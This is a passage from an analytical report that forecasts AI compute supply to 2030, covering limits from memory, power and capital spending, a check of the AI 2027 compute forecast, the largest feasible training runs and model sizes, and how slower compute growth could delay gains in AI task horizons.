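If every chip has 288 GB, memory limits how many accelerators the industry can make. Designers can use stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, which cuts each chip's memory to 192 GB and lets the same number of dies supply 1.5 times as many chips. Packaging then becomes the limit, and the industry can make about 25% more accelerators than in the first row. The packaging figure may be a little low, because some of DIGITIMES' wafers could be for ordinary server processors.

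The Korean journalist 이 reports in *"일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다* that Nvidia may use eight-high memory stacks in Rubin Ultra, and that Samsung and SK Hynix are preparing to mass-produce them for Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027. These stacks cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte. The Russian site iXBT, citing DigiTimes, says most Rubin products will keep twelve-high stacks. SK Hynix says its next generation of dies will hold more, which would offset much of the capacity lost by using shorter stacks.

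When a part is scarce, designers use less of it and suppliers build more, which makes some other input the limit. A forecast that treats memory as the limit and holds it at 288 GB per chip would miss these responses. But chips with less memory are less useful for work that needs a lot of it, such as running agents, so a higher chip count overstates the gain.

### Power and buildings

Rubin relaxes the power limit, at least for 8-bit arithmetic. With Epoch AI's multipliers, a GB300 needs about 3.4 kW of facility power, or 1.4 kW per H100e, and a Rubin GPU at its maximum setting needs about 5.6 kW, or 0.64 kW per H100e. A gigawatt of new data centres can therefore hold more than twice as much 8-bit compute with Rubin GPUs as with GB300s. In 16-bit arithmetic, compute per watt improves almost not at all, because Rubin's speed has risen only about as much as its power use.

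If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, makers will sell about 82 million H100e in 2027. If 60% of the GPUs are Rubins and the rest are GB300s, these chips would need about 62 GW of facility power worldwide, including 45 GW in the United States if its share stays at 72%. That is more than the 38 GW of data centres of all kinds that US developers started in the year to October. With the lower power multiplier, the US requirement is about 34 GW, which is still nearly all of that 38 GW. Many chips sold in 2027 would probably have to wait for data centre space.

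Morgan Stanley also forecasts that the United States will be short of 32 GW of power for data centres through 2028. That much power would run GB300s equivalent to 23 million H100s, or Rubins equivalent to 50 million, so the same power shortfall means a larger compute shortfall as chips improve.

Building a data centre usually takes a year or more, and waiting for a grid connection can delay the opening of a finished building. Texas paused data-centre connections in August 2026. Such a pause sets back sites still waiting for a connection and makes sites that already have power more valuable. Developers can look for power in other states or generate it on site, so it is safer to count affected projects as late until their owners cancel them than to subtract them all from the national total.

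Suppliers are more optimistic about power. Wei said TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check the progress and electricity supply of cloud companies' data centres, and that the results were very positive. SK Hynix expects the power that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). Both companies want to justify their expansion, but TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that customers couldn't power. Secured power may also include contracts for electricity that won't arrive for years, which would reconcile SK Hynix's expectation with Morgan Stanley's shortfall.

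### Money

The hyperscalers' capital spending has more than doubled in a year. Amazon's free cash flow is already negative, so it must use savings, borrow or raise money from investors to pay for its expansion. It can still buy chips, but its purchases now depend on lenders and shareholders, who may change their minds.

Higher memory prices also mean each dollar buys less. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives TrendForce's average HBM price as $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, the memory on a 288 GB chip would go from about $3,800 to $8,500. If shipments also grow 55%, the industry would pay 3.4 times as much for 1.55 times the memory.

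Ordinary memory and storage are also becoming more expensive. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) expects the large cloud providers' capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and storage taking 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Setting total spending in 2026 at 100 shows what this implies:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 150 |
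| Memory and storage | 47 | 102 |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 |

Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by 9%, which is hard to believe because TrendForce also expects NVL72 racks to grow by more than 50%. SK Hynix expects capital spending to grow by over 60% in 2027, but even with 60% growth, spending on everything else would be slightly below its 2026 level. For that spending to grow by 50%, total spending would have to rise by about 82%.

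Either the cloud companies will spend more than forecast, or they will buy less hardware, or memory will take less than 68% of spending. Most supply forecasts leave out the possibility that the companies will buy less hardware. Money could limit supply in 2027 even if capital spending reaches a record, because memory makers are taking so much of it.

### Large orders as evidence

Amazon Web Services plans to add two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. If it adds a million each year, the 2027 GPUs would be about 4% of the accelerators that packaging capacity would allow that year. If each GPU has 288 GB of memory, the two million would need 576 million GB of HBM, equal to 16% of the 2026 supply. They would also need 7 GW of facility power if they are GB300s, or 11 GW if they are Rubins.

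The order shows that Amazon wants the chips and expects to have somewhere to put them, but it doesn't increase the supply of memory or electricity. If supply falls short, Amazon may get its two million chips by taking a larger share, which would affect who has the chips but not the total. Adding up announced orders to estimate world supply would count chips that suppliers can't make, and might count some twice, once as a cloud company's order and again as its customer's.

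SK Hynix's claim that demand is twice supply should also be treated with caution. Customers who expect to get only half of what they ask for have a reason to ask for double, and they can ask Samsung and Micron for the same memory. Signed contracts with deposits are better evidence of demand than requests, and delivered chips are better evidence than contracts.

### Grading the AI 2027 forecast

One detailed supply forecast is now old enough to check. Dean (2025) published *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about very rapid AI progress. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This rate combines yearly growth by a factor of 1.65 in chip production and 1.35 in performance per unit of chip area. Dean's definition of an H100e gives nearly the same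 values as Epoch AI's.

| End of year | Dean's forecast (million H100e) | Estimate from sales (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | about 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | – |

The figure of 53 million is an extrapolation, but sales had probably passed 40 million by the end of September 2026, three months earlier than forecast. If the trend continues, they will pass 100 million in the third quarter of 2027. The forecast was good for 2025 and about a quarter too low for 2026, so this part of the scenario was not extreme.

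Dean was also right about packaging. He started from a doubling of TSMC's packaging capacity each year and lowered that to a factor of 1.65 to allow for harder manufacturing. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Dean thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028. So far they haven't been the main limit, although TSMC's rush to add 3 nm capacity suggests that there is less spare wafer capacity than he expected.

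Dean's power forecast was much worse. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW a year later. Epoch AI's method gives twice as much for each date, and even the lower multiplier gives at least 20 GW for 2025. Dean assumed that an H100e in 2025 would need 750 watts, about half of what a GB300 needs. His spending forecast of $600 billion for 2026 also looks low, since the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion in the third quarter, though not all of it on AI.

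Whether the forecast for 2027 proves accurate will depend partly on the unit used to measure supply. Dean expected a Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it is only about four times as fast. Supply could therefore exceed his forecast of 100 million when measured by 8-bit speed but fall short of it for 16-bit training.

### Projections to 2030

Few forecasters give a figure for the total stock in 2030, but their growth rates imply one. The first two rows below start from a stock of 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 33 million that makers sold that year. Dean's row starts from his own total for 2027. He expected wafer shortages to slow growth in chip production to 1.25 times a year after that. Combined with his rate for chip performance, this means the total computing power of the chips produced each year grows 1.7 times a year.

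| Basis | Growth in yearly sales | Stock at end of 2030 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's sales trend continues | 2.5× | 2,100 |
| SK Hynix's forecast of AI infrastructure spending | 1.8× | 780 |
| Dean's rates after 2027 | 1.7× | 660 |
| US construction stays at its 2026 rate | – | 380 able to run |

SK Hynix expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow 40% a year to 2030. The second row adds Epoch AI's historical rate of 30% more compute per dollar each year, though rising memory prices may slow this improvement. The last row assumes that US developers start 38 GW a year, that all of it goes to AI, that the rest of the world builds in proportion, and that new chips need as little power per H100e as Rubin.

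The scenario in the first row is very unlikely. At Rubin's efficiency, 2.1 billion H100e would need nearly 1,400 GW, slightly more than the 1,350 GW that Dean projects for the entire US power system in 2027. Chips would have to become several times more efficient in four years, and the grid would also have to expand hugely.

A stock of 780 million is much easier to reach. It would need about 500 GW at Rubin's efficiency, or 250 GW if the power per H100e halved again. Construction at the 2026 rate would bring the total supply to roughly 270 GW by 2030, including the power existing chips need. The most plausible range is therefore 400 to 800 million H100e, or about 8 to 15 times the stock at the end of 2026. The stock would be at the lower end only if efficiency stopped improving after Rubin and construction did not speed up, which would be surprising given how much both have improved since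 2024. Passing the upper end would take more electricity than developers are now preparing to use, and enough memory factories to keep HBM growing without taking most of the world's DRAM.

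## The largest training run and model the hardware allows

Even the largest developer uses only a small part of the world's chips for any one model. How many chips it can run together, and for how long, limits how much arithmetic goes into training. Memory separately limits the model's size, because a model that doesn't fit into a group of closely linked chips becomes slow and expensive to use.

### The arithmetic of one run

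Rearranging the formula for MFU gives the compute of a training run:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × MFU × seconds**

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at an MFU of 35%. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s:

10⁵ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is far larger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 MW in August 2026. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of other IT equipment, so a site of that size could hold about 453,000 of them. Each has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

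4.53 × 10⁵ × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This assumes that the GPU itself draws 1,200 watts. At 1,000 watts, the site could hold a fifth more GPUs and reach 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. SpaceX's share prospectus supports the smaller number, since it lists 110,000 GB200s and at least 330,000 GB300s, or 440,000 in total.

The site has since grown, and by the end of November Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. The new chips need about as much power per H100e as the Blackwells already there, so they are probably Blackwells too, and the H100e figure can safely be converted to 16-bit speed.

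| Hardware, running for 100 days at 35% MFU | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 |
| Colossus 2 in August 2026, if all GB200s | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 7 |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 9 |

The last column compares each run with Grok 4, the largest run that has a public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All of Colossus 2 could now do that much arithmetic in 11 days.

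Even estimates for well-studied models are rough. For GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% MFU, that gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Much less is known about the models of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the training compute of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and either model could have used more than Grok 4. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had used less. The largest single site at the end of 2025 could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of that size was possible for a model released in 2026, but it isn't known whether any developer did one.

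### Precision, reinforcement learning and length

Training in 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's peak speed, though not always its useful output. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of many models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, but treated only one model, MiniMax-M2, as an 8-bit run.

Reinforcement learning lowers MFU. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15% to 35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If Colossus 2 spent half of the 100 days on reinforcement learning at 10% MFU, average MFU would fall to 22.5% and total compute to 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

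A developer can also train for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But chips, budgets and training methods improve so quickly that starting early has a cost. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods during the run. If these improve by a factor of G each year, a run lasting L years achieves an amount of useful training proportional to:

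**L × G^(−L)**

The best length for a training run, in years, is L = 1 ÷ ln G, where G is the factor of improvement each year. With a tenfold yearly improvement, the best length is about 160 days, and with a fivefold improvement it is about 230 days. Developers can add chips partway through a run, so these aren't strict limits, but they show why runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers use more chips or link several clusters.

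### Records for a single site

A training run is easiest to organise when all the chips are in one place. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. This estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data to reflect uncertainty, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

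| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

Extending the trend to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.45 million H100e, almost exactly the latest estimate for Colossus 2. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

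Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight site should then reach 2 million H100e, followed by QTS Cedar Rapids at 3.5 million and Hyperion at 3.7 million. Extending the trend to January 2028 gives 5.3 million, so even Hyperion would be about 30% below the trend. Delays are more likely than early openings.

A developer may not be able to use all of a record-setting site for one run. Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming tools, also use Colossus 2, for example. Rankings can be uncertain too, because Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first in early November, at 1,037 MW, because it used the August estimate for Colossus 2.

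### Training across several sites

A developer can exceed the capacity of its largest site by training one model across several sites. Usually, each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every training step, the sites exchange the parameter changes they have calculated, average them and apply the average to every copy.

This requires a lot of network capacity. If the model has a trillion parameters and the change to each one takes two bytes, a site must send 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds and the transfer can use all of that time, the site needs a connection of 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Optical fibre can carry that much, but the developer has to lease or build the connection.

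Distance is less of a problem for this method. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which is tiny compared with a ten-second step. Distance would be a serious problem if the developer split each layer of the model between sites, because the sites would have to exchange results several times per layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges in each, the signal delay alone would add two seconds to every small batch of text, and a training step contains many small batches.

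Sites can also exchange changes less often. Exchanging them every 50 steps would cut the average traffic in the example from 1.6 terabits to 32 gigabits per second. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each token. Adding sites also increases the amount of text in each step, and beyond some point the extra text improves the update very little. If one site fails or has slower chips, the others may have to wait.

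Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between sites because one site can update the model while the others generate attempts at problems. The others only have to send back text and occasionally receive new parameters. Sending a trillion one-byte parameters every ten minutes takes about 13 gigabits per second.

According to Epoch AI, training across several campuses was still uncommon in June 2026, and developers had demonstrated it only for runs smaller than the largest ones. Google has the most experience with this. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, which summarises work by SemiAnalysis, calls Colossus 1 the largest single cluster of its time but treats Google as an exception because it is skilled at training across data centres.

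Google also has the most to gain from linking sites. In Epoch AI's June dataset, its largest site had about 310,000 H100e. Four sites in and around Omaha, Council Bluffs and Lincoln had about 510,000 together, so linking them would allow a run 1.6 times as large. All 15 Google sites due to be operating by August had about 2.2 million, seven times as much as the largest site. A company with most of its chips at one or two sites would gain much less.

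### How memory limits model size

Training compute doesn't determine how expensive a model is to use. To answer requests quickly, a model should fit in the high-bandwidth memory of one scale-up domain, with enough room left for its users' key-value caches. The table assumes one byte per parameter and leaves half of the memory for these caches.

| System | Memory (terabytes) | Model size (trillion parameters) | Time to read all the memory once |
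|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU H100 server | 0.64 | 0.3 | 24 milliseconds |
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 23 milliseconds |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20.0 | 10 | 35 milliseconds |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.0 | 10 | 13 milliseconds |

The last column shows the maximum speed at which a system can generate text when its memory is full. When many people use a model together, the chips read nearly all the parameters and every user's cache to produce one more token for each person. A full GB200 rack can therefore generate at most about 43 tokens a second for each user, and a full GB300 rack about 29, because it has more memory to read at the same speed. Rubin's faster memory raises the limit to nearly 80, assuming it meets Nvidia's target of 22 terabytes per second per GPU. Chu and colleagues expect the first shipments to be closer to 20.

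A larger model can still run on the same hardware, but it leaves less memory for the cache that each conversation needs. Suppose each token takes 100 kilobytes of cache, so that a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes. With half its memory free, a GB200 rack can hold 670 of these conversations. If the parameters fill 90% of the memory, it can hold only 134, and the rack's cost per conversation is five times as high. Nvidia offers separate storage for caches, which frees memory when a user pauses but is slower to read than the rack's own memory.

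The developer can instead split the model between racks, with one rack running the first half of the layers and passing its results to the next. This moves little data between racks but adds some delay. Using four bits per parameter instead of eight doubles the number of parameters that fit, but may reduce accuracy. A developer may accept the delay and any loss of accuracy for a model that it sells at a high price to a few customers.

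Elon Musk's figures for xAI's models show that the limit isn't absolute. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. At one byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of almost five H100 servers before handling any requests, and a 6-trillion-parameter model would fit in a GB200 rack with half the memory free.

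### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, although it uses only some of them for each token. A 6.7-trillion-parameter model that uses 5% of its parameters per token needs as much memory as any other model of that size, but only as much arithmetic as one with 335 billion parameters.

The 5% model also needs more users at once to keep the chips busy. An ordinary model on a GB200 needs a batch of about 300 users before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. In the 5% model, each parameter works on only one token in 20, so the batch has to be 20 times larger, or about 6,000 users. If half the memory of a GB200 rack holds the cache, each user gets about 1.1 gigabytes, enough for 11,000 tokens in the earlier example. Longer conversations leave room for fewer users and raise the cost of each token.

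The links between chips matter more too. Experts, the parts of the model that handle different tokens, sit on different GPUs, so every token has to travel between GPUs in each layer. A model with 60 layers that sends 16,000 one-byte numbers to each of eight experts and back in every layer would move about 15 megabytes per token. A GPU's link within the rack could carry 59,000 tokens a second, but its network card could carry only 3,300. If each token takes 200 billion FLOP, a GB200's arithmetic units could process up to 25,000 tokens a second. Sending this data over the network would therefore leave most of the GPU's speed unused.

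### Comparing the two limits

A rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research makes it possible to compare training compute with memory. The rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter for a model that uses all its parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training compute is then 120 times the square of the number of parameters.

For 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, that gives a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, five times as many as an H100 server can hold with half its memory free. The cluster's owner could train a model too large to serve cheaply on the same chips. Colossus 2 could train a model with about 6 trillion parameters, close to what a GB200 rack can hold. Rack-scale systems have therefore closed most of the gap between the largest model a cluster can train and the largest it can serve cheaply.

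A mixture-of-experts model, by contrast, with 10 trillion parameters and 5% of them used per token, would need about 1,500 trillion training tokens to use up 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Published training sets have tens of trillions. The developer would run short of memory or text before compute. It could use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning or use more parameters for each token.

Reinforcement learning also depends on memory, because the model has to generate attempts before the developer can train it on them. It generates each attempt one token at a time, and adding chips to run other attempts doesn't make that attempt finish sooner. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 39 minutes at 43 tokens a second. If each round of training waits for the previous one, a developer can complete about 3,700 rounds in 100 days. If the model is split over slow links and generates only ten tokens a second,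 the developer can complete about 860.

Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. A scale-up domain that holds the whole model is therefore useful during training as well as after release.

### What else needs the chips

Only a small share of a developer's compute may go to the final runs that produce its models, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows. Epoch AI estimated this spending from leaked financial figures and its own estimates of each run.

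| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other research | About $4.5 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion |

OpenAI's final training runs accounted for 9.6% of its research spending, or about 7% of all its compute spending. These percentages are inexact because the leaked figures include a forecast for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years.

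The pattern is similar at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of spending on research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs usually achieve a higher MFU than experiments, so their share of the arithmetic is larger than their share of spending. If OpenAI's final runs had an MFU of 35% and its other research 15%, final runs would have done about 20% of the research arithmetic.

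Experiments take so much compute because mistakes in a large run are expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who said developers want to be sure their methods are right before committing to a long pre-training run. The article also notes that Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. OpenAI's research spending was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5.

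Inference compute grows with the number of users. Serving three tokens takes as much arithmetic as training on one, so a developer that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens will use as much compute again to serve 90 trillion. Inference also needs more chips for the same arithmetic because its model FLOP utilization (MFU) is lower. If the developer moves chips from inference to a new training run, it loses the revenue they were earning.

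That revenue may not last long. At $2.35 per H100-hour, 100 days on all of Colossus 2 would cost about $8.3 billion, close to Anthropic's compute spending for the entire third quarter of 2026. A model that sold well for six months would have to earn $46 million a day just to repay the training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and reported stronger results from Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Anthropic still recommended Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so a newer model doesn't immediately end an older one's revenue.

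Very large models can also arrive late. Musk told investors that Grok 5 would launch in early 2026. Jin (2026) reports in *Она точно лучше Grok 4.5 и может обойти Kimi* that Musk announced a smaller model with 2 trillion parameters that July. In November he said Grok 5 was still two or three months away.

The division of compute may change as AI systems do more research. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 20% for customers, 20% for generating training data and 35% for experiments. But that forecast depends on the very rapid progress in the AI 2027 scenario, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's accounts.

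### Feasible runs to 2030

The table below estimates the largest training run that a leading developer could reasonably do at the end of each year. It starts from 53 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, including 33 million that year. If yearly sales then grow by a factor of 1.4 each year, the cumulative total reaches about 380 million in 2030, or about 780 million if the factor is 1.82. These totals are close to the low and high ends of the plausible range for supply.

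The other assumptions stay the same each year. Seventy per cent of the chips are running, and the developer uses 15% of those, slightly more than OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. The developer uses a quarter of its chips for one 100-day run, which takes 7% of its compute for the year, the same as the share of OpenAI's 2024 spending that went to final runs. The chips achieve 35% of half their 8-bit peak, which for Blackwell is 35% of the 16-bit peak.

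| End of year | H100e in the run, sales growing 1.4× | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e in the run, sales growing 1.82× | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.4 million | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 million | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 2.6 million | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 million | 8.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 4.3 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 5.8 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 6.7 million | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 11 million | 3.3 × 10²⁸ |
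| 2030 | 10 million | 3.0 × 10²⁸ | 21 million | 6.2 × 10²⁸ |

The 2027 figures are close to Epoch AI's earlier forecast of about 2.5 million H100e, which extended the trend in training runs. Doubling the share of chips or the length of the run would double every figure in the table. Training entirely in 16-bit arithmetic on Rubin GPUs would cut them by slightly more than half.

One site could host the 2027 run if Cedar Rapids or Hyperion opens on time and the developer can use the whole site. By 2030, the run would need 4.6 to 9.4 GW of IT power at Rubin's efficiency. The largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. Unless chips become much more efficient or sites much larger, the developer would have to link two to four sites of that size.

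Growth in training compute would also slow sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Continuing that trend from Grok 4 would require a run of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. Even in the faster supply case, a developer that used all its chips for a full year would reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a third of that.

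## How usable compute affects the pace of AI progress

Using idle chips gives developers a one-time increase in compute. After that, progress depends on how fast the supply of compute grows and how much more developers learn to do with it.

### Converting a one-off gain into months

A one-off gain can be expressed as the time that ordinary growth would have taken to deliver it. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, and some change multiplies usable compute by a factor of m, then:

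**months gained = 12 × ln m ÷ ln g**

At the end of 2025, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter. Switching on the other 4 million would have multiplied running compute by 1.25. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5 times a year:

12 × ln 1.25 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.9 months

Clearing a backlog gains about as much time as the assumed lag of three months, because it only brings forward chips that would soon have been put into use anyway. Clearing the backlog of September 2026, about 30% of all chips sold, would have gained nearly five months, although part of that backlog was unavoidable.

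A single firm can gain much more. If xAI raised its model FLOPs utilization from 11% to 40%, it would get 3.6 times as much useful work from the same chips, equal to 17 months of compute growth at 2.5 times a year. For a firm that quadruples its compute every year, the same gain equals 11 months of growth.

The table applies the formula to improvements that the whole industry might plausibly make.

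| Change | Useful compute multiplied by | Months of growth at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chips running, 70% to 80% | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| Occupancy, 70% to 85% | 1.21 | 2.5 |
| MFU, 35% to 43% | 1.23 | 2.7 |
| All of these together | 1.70 | 7.0 |

None of these changes affects the growth rate afterwards. If a firm took two years to raise its MFU from 11% to 40% while its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, its useful compute would grow about 4.8-fold a year during those two years and then return to 2.5-fold.

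### When developers run out of share to gain

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI argues that this can last only a few more years. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply.

For developers to keep quadrupling their compute after that, chipmakers would have to quadruple the computing power they sell each year. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of about 3.1 annually (4 ÷ 1.3). Epoch AI says only that capital spending would have to "more than double" each year. Even doubling would take AI capital spending from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $4 trillion in 2029, and growing by a factor of 3.1 a year would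 take it above $9 trillion. Since $1 trillion is almost 1% of world economic output, Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Spending has grown faster since Epoch AI published the argument in May 2026. The hyperscalers' capital spending more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, but the total computing power of all chips sold grew only about 2.6 times in the latest year measured. Some of the money went to higher prices, especially for memory. Epoch AI also projected in June that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so operating cash alone couldn't pay for further doubling.

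Compute would keep growing during a slowdown. Chipmakers sold an estimated 33 million H100 equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million. If spending on chips then stayed flat and each dollar bought 30% more compute every year, the total would still grow by about 80% in 2027, 58% in 2028 and 48% in 2029. A developer whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would need 18 months to quadruple it, compared with 12 months at fourfold growth.

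### Task horizons under a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress in AI agents. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The 50% time horizon of the most capable models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

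Their model has two equations:

**time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)**

**rate of improvement in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × experimental compute^λ**

F is a function estimated from data. In the second equation, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up research. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ ÷ β times that rate. Compute therefore raises the time horizon directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through better algorithms. If F is a power law, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

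To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, because models in a family share nearly the same algorithms. A single power law explained about 91% of the variation in horizon within each group of results, and 95% after they corrected for differences in the amount of training data. Doubling training compute raised the horizon by about 37%. At that rate, if all the extra compute went into training and algorithms stayed the same, the chips waiting at the end of 2025 would have added 11% to the horizon, and xAI's improvement in MFU would add 80%.

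In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, the model forecasts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, AI reaches that horizon seven years later than the trend suggests.

The delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 arrives a year late, while one due in 2031 arrives three years late. The delays also depend heavily on the shape of F. The data levelled off slightly for the largest models, and allowing for this increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

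The dates are probably too late, because the time horizon has been growing faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR's newer estimate of a doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that starting rate, AI would reach more of the milestones before compute slowed. But under the proportional rule, the doubling time would still rise from 131 days to about 200 if developers' compute growth fell from 4 to 2.5 times a year.

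The most disputed assumption is that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth while staff growth continues would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model rules out the possibility that AI systems could do enough research to make up for slower compute growth.

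### Getting more from the same chips

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, so AI can improve even if the number of chips doesn't change. Estimates of how fast the required compute falls differ widely. The table combines figures collected by Tadepalli and in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) with an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues derive from time horizons.

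| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× | – |
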